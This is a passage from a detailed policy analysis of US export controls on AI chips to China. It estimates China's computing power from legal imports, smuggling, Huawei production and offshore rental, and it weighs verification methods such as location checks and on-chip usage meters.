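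"Significant" means a combined processing score above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H200s or 330 B200s would reach that score. In February 2025, DeepSeek served its users on roughly 1,800 H800s, which would score more than twice the limit. On the earlier assumptions, 760 H200s support only about 2,000 AI workers, so a large company would need a licence to run its business from a single site.

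The limit applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked" ones, which share resources and balance work between them. A Chinese company could in principle rent 700 H200s at each of ten unconnected sites and stay below the limit at every one. It could not easily train a frontier model that way, because chips at different sites could not exchange results fast enough. Serving users would be much easier, since each site could run its own copies of the model, though the company would lose some efficiency by not shifting work between sites. The threshold therefore seems better suited to stopping training than deployment, even though BIS says it wants to prevent the "training or running" of advanced models.

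BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that people see online, reasoning that they do not pose the same threat. This leaves one of the largest civilian uses of AI chips unrestricted. The exemption depends on how the chips are used, and the same chips could run a language model an hour later.

The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because a chip that never leaves the country is never exported. A Chinese company can therefore still rent chips in Virginia that it may no longer freely rent in Malaysia. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Carnegie analysis that says Chinese companies probably prefer other countries because American agencies can gather intelligence more easily in the United States. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December that there was "largely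 no difference" between using chips remotely and having them. That is nearly right for deployment, since a company that rents chips gets the same tokens as one that owns them, but the chips' owner, or the owner's government, can switch off the service.

The rule may also prove hard to enforce or defend. Morrison Foerster thinks some of its statements about whether earlier rentals were legal are open to challenge. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) had never seen that before. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, and the 12 million threshold is an obvious point for them to challenge.

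### Training, military users and deployment

None of these thresholds restricts only training or only deployment, but the choice of measure affects which is restricted more. The 2022 and 2023 rules were based on limits on link speed and processing score, which hinder training most. Limits on memory hinder deployment more, so the restriction on high-bandwidth memory and the H20 ban are the strongest measures against it, whether or not officials intended this. BIS stated most clearly in the November 2026 rule that it wants to restrict the running of models.

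Rules about military users depend on the buyer rather than the chip. BIS keeps a list of organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence, and it separately restricts sales for military and intelligence purposes. A listed organisation can try to buy through a subsidiary, so in September 2025 BIS extended the listing to companies at least half owned by listed ones. In November, after a trade truce with Beijing, it suspended the extension for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

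Under the January 2026 rule, BIS asks exporters of the H200 to certify that the buyers and remote users are not military. BIS had largely given up this approach in 2022, when it restricted chips for the whole country.

### Bills before Congress

BIS can reverse its own policy quickly, as it did with the H20, and many members of Congress want to limit that freedom. On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the bill contains three measures on chips and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. The measures were not yet law as of 9 December.

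The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips, such as the B200, to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). BIS already refuses these sales as a matter of policy, but the act would stop a president from allowing them by announcement, as happened with the H200. The H200 would apparently remain on sale. The act would therefore affect deployment more over time, as American companies replaced their H200s with newer chips that Chinese companies could not buy.

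The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way to detect diversion, such as a location check. The March 2026 version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the government up to a year to impose this requirement. The Match Act concerns chipmaking machines. *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance* (Martindale, 2026) reported in June that the Match Act was causing tension with the Dutch government even as the Netherlands joined an American-led alliance on chip supply.

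## How much computing power the controls keep from China

A Chinese company that cannot legally import the AI chip it wants can buy a chip from Huawei instead, buy the one it wants from smugglers, or rent it in another country. The effect of the controls depends on how much computing power China gets by all these routes. No government publishes that figure, but analysts using company accounts, indictments and press reports estimate that it was equivalent to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100s around the start of 2026, or 14% of the 20 million worldwide.

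### Adding up the supply

Aqib Zakaria estimated each route separately in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, converting every chip into H100s by its arithmetic speed.

| Source | H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Huawei chips, many with foreign-made parts | 701,000 | 560,000–1.1 million for all Chinese chips |
| Other Chinese chips | 203,000 | Included above |
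| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.84 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies and their accounts reveal most of their Chinese sales. The main uncertainty is how many A100s China bought before October 2022, when Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide.

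Zakaria relied largely on company reports for Chinese chips and counted about 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 650,000 of the 910C. The chips' performance is more uncertain than their number, because weak software can make an Ascend run well below its rated speed.

Smuggling is much harder to measure. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) says that six news outlets independently reported large-scale smuggling in 2024. The most careful estimate since then, in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), combines two methods. The first looks at the export side. Epoch AI listed alleged cases equivalent to about 282,000 H100s, allowed for false allegations, and assumed that journalists and investigators detect between 10% and 80% of the trade. This gave a median of 530,000. The second method multiplies the likely number of dealers in China by the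 volume each handles, which gave 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Two cases make up nearly 90% of the listed total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. In the other, journalists found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, seemed to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. If either allegation is badly wrong, the estimate will fall substantially. Epoch AI's median is higher than Zakaria's mostly because Epoch AI assumes more of the smuggled chips were Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100s.

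Trade statistics offer some independent support. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy the equivalent of about 180,000 H100s. That is consistent with a total of several hundred thousand, but it doesn't show whether the true figure is near the top or the bottom of the range.

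### Chips rented abroad

Offshore access is the largest and least certain part of Zakaria's total. Zakaria simulated it from ranges for known projects, chiefly a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, and added a multiplier for undiscovered projects. In two of the better-documented deals, ByteDance planned to use 36,000 B200s in Malaysia (Reuters, *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, 2026) and Tencent arranged to use 15,000 in Japan for $1.2 billion (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Together these chips equal about 130,000 H100s, an eighth of Zakaria's estimate.

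The true figure could be much higher. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the world's 20 million H100 equivalents are available to rent. The large American cloud companies would not tell Zakaria what share of their capacity serves Chinese firms.

Chinese companies seem able to use rented chips abroad for large training runs. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. Zakaria thought delays between distant sites would prevent this, but a training cluster in Malaysia only has to communicate quickly within itself. A reader of his article suggested that China's limits on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. If so, rented chips are better for training than for running a Chinese hospital's records system. They still help deployment indirectly, because each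 training run abroad frees chips at home to serve users.

The American rule of November 2026 could cut off this whole supply, which would reduce China's total computing power by 36%. To keep a million H100 equivalents below the rule's threshold, Chinese companies would have to spread them over about 1,350 unconnected sites. But the loss could be far smaller, because many of these companies hold contracts of five to seven years and the US government will consider licences case by case.

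The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cost Nvidia $44–62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). At roughly $40,000 a chip, that is more than a million Blackwells, or over 2.5 million H100 equivalents. This suggests that offshore capacity was about to grow very quickly, although a revenue forecast is weak evidence of where chips would have gone, and this one presumably includes some lost sales to other customers.

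### Two checks on the total

In a second article with the same title, ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino worked backwards from the computing that Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models. Corvino also arrived at 2.8 million, without seeing Zakaria's result first. This method involves more guesswork, and both writers warn that they could be wrong by a lot.

An official figure gives a rough check on Zakaria's count of the chips inside China. Another comment on Zakaria's article cites a government speech that put the country's AI computing at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if officials used the usual 16-bit measure, and Zakaria's figures add up to 1.8 million. The two totals are close, though officials may not count smuggled chips at all.

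All these totals are based on arithmetic speed, which undervalues the chips that matter most for deployment. China legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, which Zakaria counts as 224,000 H100s. Measured by memory bandwidth, they equal nearly 1.8 million H100s. The same conversion puts Nvidia's total legal sales to China at about 2.1 million H100s. An H20's value for deployment lies between the two measures, so China could run considerably more AI than its 2.8 million H100 equivalents imply, and it got much of that capacity legally.

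### The chips TSMC made for Huawei

Much of Huawei's share of the supply is due to one failure to enforce the controls. The United States had barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei, but in 2024 Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC's wafers through a front company, Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. The wafers yielded an estimated three million dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's calculations.

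A 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two, so the chips Zakaria counted needed about 1.9 million dies. The dies from TSMC would have been enough for all of these chips, with a million left over for faulty chips and later production. Huawei also used dies from SMIC, China's leading foundry, and the exact split between the two suppliers is unknown.

Huawei needed memory as well, and it got most of it legally. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in the last months of 2024, before American restrictions took effect. A 910C needs eight of the 16-gigabyte stacks, so this was enough for about 1.6 million chips if none were lost in assembly.

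The front company and the rush to buy memory may together account for nearly all of Huawei's 701,000 H100 equivalents, a quarter of China's total. Neither is easy to repeat under the later rules on foundries and memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stock of foreign memory in 2026.

### What the H200 could have added

The January 2026 decision to allow H200 sales could have changed these figures more than any other step. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, estimated the effect in *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*. American customers had bought slightly under two million H200s and comparable AMD chips the year before, so the rule's cap of 50% of that volume would allow about 890,000 to go to China. IAPS calculated that this would raise China's processing power by over 250% relative to its projected 2026 baseline, and its inference capacity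 by even more, because the H200 has a lot of fast memory.

IAPS's 250% figure probably compares the H200s to the computing power China would otherwise add in 2026, not to everything it already had. By arithmetic speed, 890,000 H200s equal 890,000 H100s, which is a 250% increase only if the baseline is about 360,000, a fifth of what Zakaria counted inside China. Measured against Zakaria's 1.8 million, the increase would be about 50%, which is still very large for a single decision.

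IAPS also estimated that DeepSeek could serve over 800 million users a month, about as many as OpenAI reported, with 100,000 H200s. On the earlier assumptions for serving R1, those chips would generate about 20 trillion tokens a month. Each user would get 25,000 tokens a month, or about 800 a day, which is enough for a few short answers. An agent generating 30 tokens a second would use 25,000 tokens in 14 minutes. The estimate is therefore plausible for a chat app but not for agents.

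IAPS calculated that 280,000 H200s would have given DeepSeek as much computing power as Colossus 2, the largest data centre of the American developer xAI, had in March 2026. IAPS also argued that American exporters could not prevent military use of the chips once they were in China.

### What arrived

Very few of the permitted Nvidia H200 chips reached users in China. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that shipments had been "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). By then the United States had approved about ten Chinese buyers. In August ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 chips each, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Reuters, 2026). American licences allowed each company up to 100,000, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs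 finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

By November the main obstacle to H200 imports was the Chinese government. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two people who said about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports to the mainland. In July Chinese officials had reportedly told companies they could buy fewer than 200,000 in all for training, and should use Chinese processors for inference where they could. Beijing was therefore limiting deployment on foreign chips more deliberately than Washington was.

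The Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips fits poorly with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Even at $20,000 each, that many chips would have cost $12 billion. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of them as sales, or the two people may have overstated the number. Nvidia's interim chief executive said in November, without giving a reason, that the company had stopped these shipments and planned no more.

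If the 600,000 chips exist and Beijing releases them, they will add a third to the stock inside China. Chinese companies have also ordered over three million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card, the RTX Pro 5500, worth more than $35 billion at list price. If the card needs no licence, its processing score must be below 4,800, which is 30% of an H100's score. The whole order would then add at most about 900,000 H100 equivalents, roughly as much as the H200 cap. Graphics cards have slower memory than the H200, so they would help more with reading requests than with writing answers. It is unclear how many Nvidia has delivered.

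### Why estimates of the gap disagree

Published estimates of the ratio of American to Chinese computing power range from 3 to nearly 200. They differ mostly because the analysts compare different things.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* gives the smallest gap, forecasting that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. CSIS counted an H20 and an H100 as one chip each, although the H20 has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. It also assumed that China bought more chips than Zakaria later found, including 790,000 A800s and H800s rather than about 240,000. Counting smuggled and rented chips, which CSIS left out, would have narrowed the gap.

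The gap is wider when measured in H100 equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, or at least 14 million H100 equivalents. That is about eight times the computing power inside China and five times China's total when chips rented abroad are included. If the United States had prevented all smuggling and offshore rental, the ratio would have been ten or eleven to one.

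The largest gaps come from comparing a year's production by Huawei and Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, but Nvidia's are far more powerful, so Huawei's chips would provide less than 4% as much computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* put the share at 4% for 2026, assuming Huawei would make two million chips, and projected that it would fall to 2% in 2027.

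| What is compared | American lead |
|---|---|
| Number of chips in each country, end of 2025 (CSIS) | 3 to 1 |
| Computing power of five US companies and China, including chips China rents | 5 to 1 |
| The same, counting only chips inside China | 8 to 1 |
| The same, without smuggled chips | 10 or 11 to 1 |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's production in 2026 (Epoch AI) | 25 to 1 |
| The same, if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory | Nearly 200 to 1 |

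The ratios of five or eight to one are the most useful for deployment today because they measure the chips each side can use. Heim's tenfold estimate was a little high on this evidence. The production figures matter for the future, but they exaggerate the gap because Nvidia sells to the whole world and China has chip designers besides Huawei.

CSIS argued that China's total number of chips matters less than whether it can gather enough for one frontier training run. It thought China could build clusters of 100,000 chips, and probably several times that. The argument is reasonable for training, but deployment still depends on the total.

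### Has the shortage held back deployment?

Prices are the best evidence that the controls have kept computing power from China. A server with eight H200s cost over 6 million yuan in mainland China at the end of October 2026, about three times as much as a year earlier. Servers with the newer Blackwell chips cost over 20 million yuan. The rise in model prices and the capacity problems at DeepSeek and at Kimi K3's developer are further evidence. So is the order for three million graphics cards, since companies would hardly spend $35 billion on a weaker product if they could get enough of the better one.

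China could still have been short of computing power even though its token use roughly quadrupled in the first half of 2026 and the official utilisation figure of 71.4% suggests that some machines were idle. When use and prices rise together, demand is growing faster than supply, even if supply is also growing quickly. The idle machines may be older chips, or groups of chips too small to run a large model.

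Server prices give some idea of how much the shortage costs. An eight-chip H200 server costs 6 million yuan, or about 21 yuan an hour per chip if it runs continuously for four years. Each chip handles 5 million tokens an hour when serving R1 at the rate SemiAnalysis measured, so the hardware costs about 4.3 yuan per million tokens, compared with 1.4 yuan at the previous year's price. The shortage therefore mainly affects low-value uses. The increase is serious for a free chat app with 200 million users, but a bank that uses an agent to do an analyst's work would barely notice it.

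US controls account for only part of the extra amount Chinese buyers pay for chips. The Chinese government was also holding back H200s while their price tripled, and memory was scarce worldwide.

How much more computing power China would have without American controls is a matter of judgement. If Chinese companies had bought freely and ended up with 20% of the world's supply, or 4 million H100 equivalents, the controls would have kept about 30% of that from them. If they had as much computing power as the five American companies relative to the size of each country's economy, they would have about 9 million, and the controls would have kept almost 70% from them. The lower figure seems closer to the truth, because Chinese AI companies earn much less than American ones and the world's chip factories could not have met so much extra demand. A 30% reduction is still substantial, but it is more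 likely to have delayed deployment by several months than by several years, because capacity inside China nearly triples in twelve months.

### Memory is the limit until about 2028

China's future supply will depend increasingly on the chips it can make itself. SMIC can already produce enough dies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, and estimated that making millions of Ascend dies a month would take no more than 20,000 of those wafers.

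High-bandwidth memory is the main constraint. Of the 1.5 million chips Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026, only about 240,000 will use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 510,000 will use stockpiled or smuggled memory. The remaining 750,000 will be 950PRs, which use slower memory that Chinese factories can already make in volume. The 950PR's memory moves 1.6 terabytes a second, half as much as the 910C's, so Huawei sells the chip for processing requests and reserves the faster memory for chips that generate answers.

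CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is projected to expand its production of high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei relied on Chinese memory, it would produce only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028, and about 3% as much memory bandwidth. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supply, worth over $40 billion, would raise Huawei's output to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

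These percentages make China's position look worse than it is in absolute terms. Huawei is expected to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, nearly half as much computing power as China had inside its borders at the start of the year. China can fall further behind the United States and still run much more AI every year. A widening gap would reassure a government worried about the ratio between the two countries, but not one worried that China will have enough AI for a particular purpose, such as searching software for flaws.

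### Lithography matters more after that

As memory becomes less scarce, the weakness of each Chinese chip will matter more. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, and its best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. Huawei can make up for this with larger dies, but these are more likely to contain a defect. At a defect rate that leaves 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone chips working, only about 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies will work.

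Huawei's long-term plan is to stack layers of circuits, a method it calls LogicFolding. Its first AI chip made this way is due in 2030, about two years after Nvidia is expected to stack more advanced layers. CSIS reported that Huawei hoped to mass-produce chips with its own advanced lithography machines by 2027. Epoch AI now thinks Chinese machines of this kind are unlikely before the 2030s.

Under optimistic assumptions about memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce the equivalent of 12–18 million H100s in 2030. That would be at most 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. It is about as much computing power as the five largest American owners had combined at the end of 2025, so by 2030 China could probably deploy today's kinds of AI throughout its economy. Its ability to keep up would depend on how much computing power the AI of 2030 needs.

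Nobody can forecast ten years ahead with much confidence. If stacking works on large chips, or Chinese companies build their own lithography machines, the controls on machines will lose most of their effect in the 2030s. If neither happens, the gap could keep growing, because Nvidia's suppliers are improving too.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Critics of the controls say they have given Huawei a protected market. Nvidia had 66% of China's AI chip market in 2024, and analysts at Bernstein expect its share to fall to about 8%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Software is one of Huawei's main weaknesses, and every developer that moves to its Ascend chips helps it find faults. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes Chinese chip software as full of bugs and badly documented. Huawei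 engineers could not get DeepSeek's R2 model to finish training on Ascend chips, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

Restrictions also shift spending to whatever they don't cover. The United States mostly does not restrict the bonding machines needed to stack chips. Besi, a leading maker of these machines, got 27% of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% by the fourth quarter.

A larger market share does not make China self-sufficient, however, because Huawei can supply most of the market while its customers still get fewer chips than they want. Performance claims also need checking. Tom's Hardware places Huawei's 950PR between the H100 and the H200, while Epoch AI gives it about half the H100's speed. The two probably used different number formats, since the 950PR does about as many 4-bit operations per second as the H100 does 8-bit operations.

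Jensen Huang argued for continuing to sell chips to China so that its developers would keep depending on American technology. Events in 2026 count against this argument. The United States allowed H200 sales and Chinese companies wanted the chips, but Beijing blocked most of the sales. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips. Huang's defenders could reply that four years of American restrictions had taught Beijing not to rely on Nvidia, and the offer came too late. That is plausible, but if so, selling chips now would not restore the dependence.

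Limits on finished chips give Huawei more customers, while limits on memory and chipmaking machines reduce the number of chips it can sell. So far the limits on supply have had the stronger effect, because Huawei already has more demand than it can meet. If memory becomes plentiful around 2030, a ban on finished chips will help Huawei more and slow AI deployment less, unless the United States and its allies can still keep the best machines out of China.

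## Whether controls can reach military and police use while sparing civilians

China's shortage of computing power affects some users more than others, because the government can supply the army and police first and leave hospitals, factories and chat apps to share what remains. A limit on total supply may therefore miss the users who most concern the US government. Controls aimed only at military and police users would avoid this problem, but they are much harder to enforce, especially once the chips are in China.

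### Who goes without when chips are scarce

Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power, and its army, police and intelligence agencies need 3 of them. Another country's export controls then halve the supply. If the state serves its security agencies first, they still get all 3 units, which are now 6% of the total, while civilian users drop from 97 units to 47. They lose 52% of their capacity, slightly more than the overall cut:

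**Civilian loss = cut in total supply ÷ civilian share of use before the cut**

In this example, controls would have to remove more than 97% of the supply before the security agencies lost anything. Even by the higher of the earlier estimates, controls have kept almost 70% of the computing power from China, well short of that level.

No public source gives the share of computing power inside China that the country's security agencies use. If it were three per cent, it would have equalled about 54,000 H100s at the start of 2026.

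Courtney Manning of the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, used similar reasoning in *Let's Bring Back “Targeted and Precise”—And Mean It* (2025) to defend H200 sales to China. Manning assumes that chips can move freely between China's private and defence sectors and that Xi Jinping puts military aims ahead of commercial ones. If so, the security agencies probably already have all the older chips they want, and extra H200s would mainly help civilians. Manning notes that the foundry SMIC can make more than enough dies for China's commercial demand, and infers that defence needs must have been "long met".

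That evidence is weak. Memory limits Chinese chip production more than dies do, and the price of H200 servers tripled in the year after October 2025, so commercial demand was clearly not met. The conclusion about defence could still be right, because an army that is supplied first can have enough chips even during a severe shortage.

It is less clear that the PLA gets priority in peacetime. Its units buy AI through small contracts, which averaged about $256,000 in 2023 and 2024, while a server with eight H200s cost about $840,000 in October 2026. The shortage affects a unit with that budget much as it affects a hospital, unless someone senior orders a company to supply the unit. Beijing would presumably give such orders in a crisis, so the example probably describes a crisis better than an ordinary year.

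### What the simple example leaves out

The PLA also depends on civilian chips indirectly, because it runs models that commercial laboratories built. If a shortage slows DeepSeek, it also slows every PLA unit waiting for its next model. Lin and Heim estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance every eight months. At that rate, a laboratory with half as many chips would reach that level about eight months later. This delay could matter a lot for finding software flaws but hardly at all for translating manuals.

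The laboratory could reduce the delay by serving fewer customers and using more of its chips for training, but that would shift the loss back to civilians. The PLA can also download open-weight models from other countries, including the United States.

The 3% figure may also be too low. Translation and medical records take a fairly predictable amount of computing, but a unit that searches foreign software for flaws can use as many agents as it can get. A laboratory developing a sonar model may want to run hundreds of experiments. The table shows what happens at different levels of need if supply halves and the security agencies still get their computing first.

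| Security agencies' needs before the cut | Their share after the cut | Civilian loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 52% |
| 10% | 20% | 56% |
| 30% | 60% | 71% |
| 60% | 100%, with a sixth of their needs unmet | 100% |

Serving the army first also reduces the state's economic growth, though only slightly when the army needs little. At 3%, civilians get 47 units, compared with 48.5 if everyone took the same proportional cut. At 30%, they get 20 units instead of 35. A government that wants AI in every factory might therefore give the army less than it asked for.

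The allocation argument is therefore strongest for the uses that the PLA and the police have documented so far, which are mostly small. It weakens as armies start running large numbers of agents. A limit on total supply would then reduce military use directly, but only after greatly reducing civilian use.

### Lists and promises

A government that wants its controls to spare civilians needs information about each chip after the sale. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes between checking where a chip is, who uses it and what they use it for. Location is the easiest to check but reveals the least about whether the user is military or civilian.

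End-user lists, such as the one BIS keeps, are cheap and don't restrict unlisted civilian firms, but a listed buyer can use a middleman. CSET's *Silicon Twist*, an older study of the PLA's purchase records, identified 97 individual AI chips. Nearly all were American designs, and the PLA had obtained them through intermediary suppliers. The study found serious limitations in both a crackdown on military suppliers and a full embargo. It recommended collecting more open-source intelligence and basing new controls on the features of high-end chips. BIS's performance thresholds are also based on chip features, and they are harder to evade because they apply regardless of the buyer.

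Middlemen remain a problem for export controls. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, reported in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through university purchases and South-East Asian transshipment. Universities are hard to classify on any list of restricted buyers because one campus can house both a medical imaging group and a weapons laboratory. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) compares the chip trade to the spyware trade, which brokers and resellers have reportedly helped to expand despite export controls.

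End-use promises, such as those the January 2026 rule requires for H200s, go further than lists because they cover what the buyer does with the chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes them as very difficult to verify inside China, where a buyer can redirect chips after import or hide the real user behind a shell company.

Inspections help only if the inspector sees the right machines. In *Written Testimony* to a House committee, Gregory Allen described smugglers who learned that an inspection was coming. They labeled other machines with the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China.

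Even a buyer who keeps the promise may end up helping the army, by publishing a model that it trained on the chips.

### Checking customers and renting out chips

A cloud company can check its customers more often than a chip seller, because it deals with them every day. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 ways of governing AI through its hardware and rated how close each was to practical use. In one method, borrowed from banking, the cloud company verifies a customer's identity, owners, key staff and stated purpose. The company can also count the chip-hours each customer uses and raise a warning when the total nears a set limit, without looking at the customer's code or data.

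Ansari rates customer checks as near-term. They need engineering and coordination but no new science. Their main weakness is that a customer who fails a check, or wants to stay under a limit, can split the work among several providers or countries. The checks also don't apply to a customer who owns the chips.

Providers can tell something about a customer's work from how much power, memory and network capacity it uses. In one test, software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, although nobody had systematically tested it against customers who tried to disguise their work. These measurements are less useful once a model is deployed, because a model that reads intercepted messages puts much the same load on a chip as one that reads customer complaints. To tell them apart, the provider would have to see the customer's code or data.

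A company that rents out a finished model, rather than just chips, sees what customers ask for and can refuse requests, as OpenAI did with some. But the customers whose requests reveal the most about their purpose also have the best reason to switch to open-weight models on their own machines.

Renting still has a large advantage over selling because the owner can switch off the service. It also deters some military users even without checks, since the PLA wants its secret work on closed networks and is unlikely to send it to an American-owned data centre in Malaysia. A Chinese airline or online shop might accept the risk of using one. Supervised renting therefore seems the best of these tools for giving civilians access to AI without directly serving the army.

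Renting chips abroad doesn't completely separate civilian from military use. A Chinese company that moves its work to rented chips abroad frees chips at home, which the army can use. A company can also train a model abroad and bring the parameters back. The November 2026 rule on offshore data centres addresses these risks mainly by requiring licences above a set volume. If BIS grants licences to well-supervised civilian services, the rule could encourage supervised renting. If it refuses most of them, Chinese customers will have more reason to buy smuggled or Chinese chips that nobody outside can check.

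### Finding out where a chip is

Location checks are meant to catch smuggling. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, compares five methods: physical, postal and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation. Feldgoise told Emily Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that a useful method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The team found that only physical inspections and ping-based geolocation met all four criteria.

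In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. It could be in Malaysia but not in China, since Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy.

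The CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. The team still recommends some inspections, especially to follow up on suspicious results. Feldgoise thinks location checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but does not expect them to end it.

R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) objects that the system could make chips less secure. CSET's preferred version would use firmware, the chip's built-in control software, to add the check to the protected area where the chip keeps its keys. R Street argues that a network connection to this area would give hackers a way in. Hackers could also attack the 39 to 500 servers the system would need, and a smuggler could keep chips where the timing is ambiguous, such as near a border. These are real engineering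 risks, but R Street does not show that they would outweigh the benefits. Also, not every chip covered by the controls has the protected area.

Smugglers could also extract the secret key from a chip and use it on an ordinary computer in Malaysia to answer the pings while the chip runs in Shenzhen. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware, which are harder to copy than a key. Their method recognised up to 100% of chips correctly, but only in small tests.

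In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told senators that Nvidia had deployed its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, against smuggling but that no company could stop smuggling alone.

Location checks have a more basic limitation in separating soldiers from civilians. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, stresses that the checks would not let anyone see what a chip is computing. This should reassure ordinary customers, but it also means that a chip sold legally to a Shanghai hospital passes the check wherever in Shanghai it goes. Location checks could reduce total supply, since smuggled chips make up about 16% of Zakaria's estimate for China, but the loss would again fall on the users Beijing served last.

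### Chips that enforce limits on their own use

Some researchers want to build the limits into the chip. In the simplest design, each chip has a meter and an allowance of computing. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until the authority that issued the allowance sends a new digital licence. Ansari describes one scheme in which chips without a valid licence run at 1% of their normal performance, so a fleet of 100,000 would do the work of 1,000.

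The circuits would take up little space. One design spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. It is harder to make the circuits resist an owner who wants to disable them. Ansari classes both meters and off-switches as still requiring research, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread widely. If work started at the end of 2026, the chips would be widespread between 2032 and 2034, by which time China may be making far more of its own.

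A meter is the most direct way to limit the volume of deployment, because it caps the work each chip can do, but it does not control who uses the chips. If an American licence allows China's chips to run at half capacity, the Chinese government can still give the army priority over that half. Switching the chips off would stop the army's work on them, but it would stop hospitals' work too.

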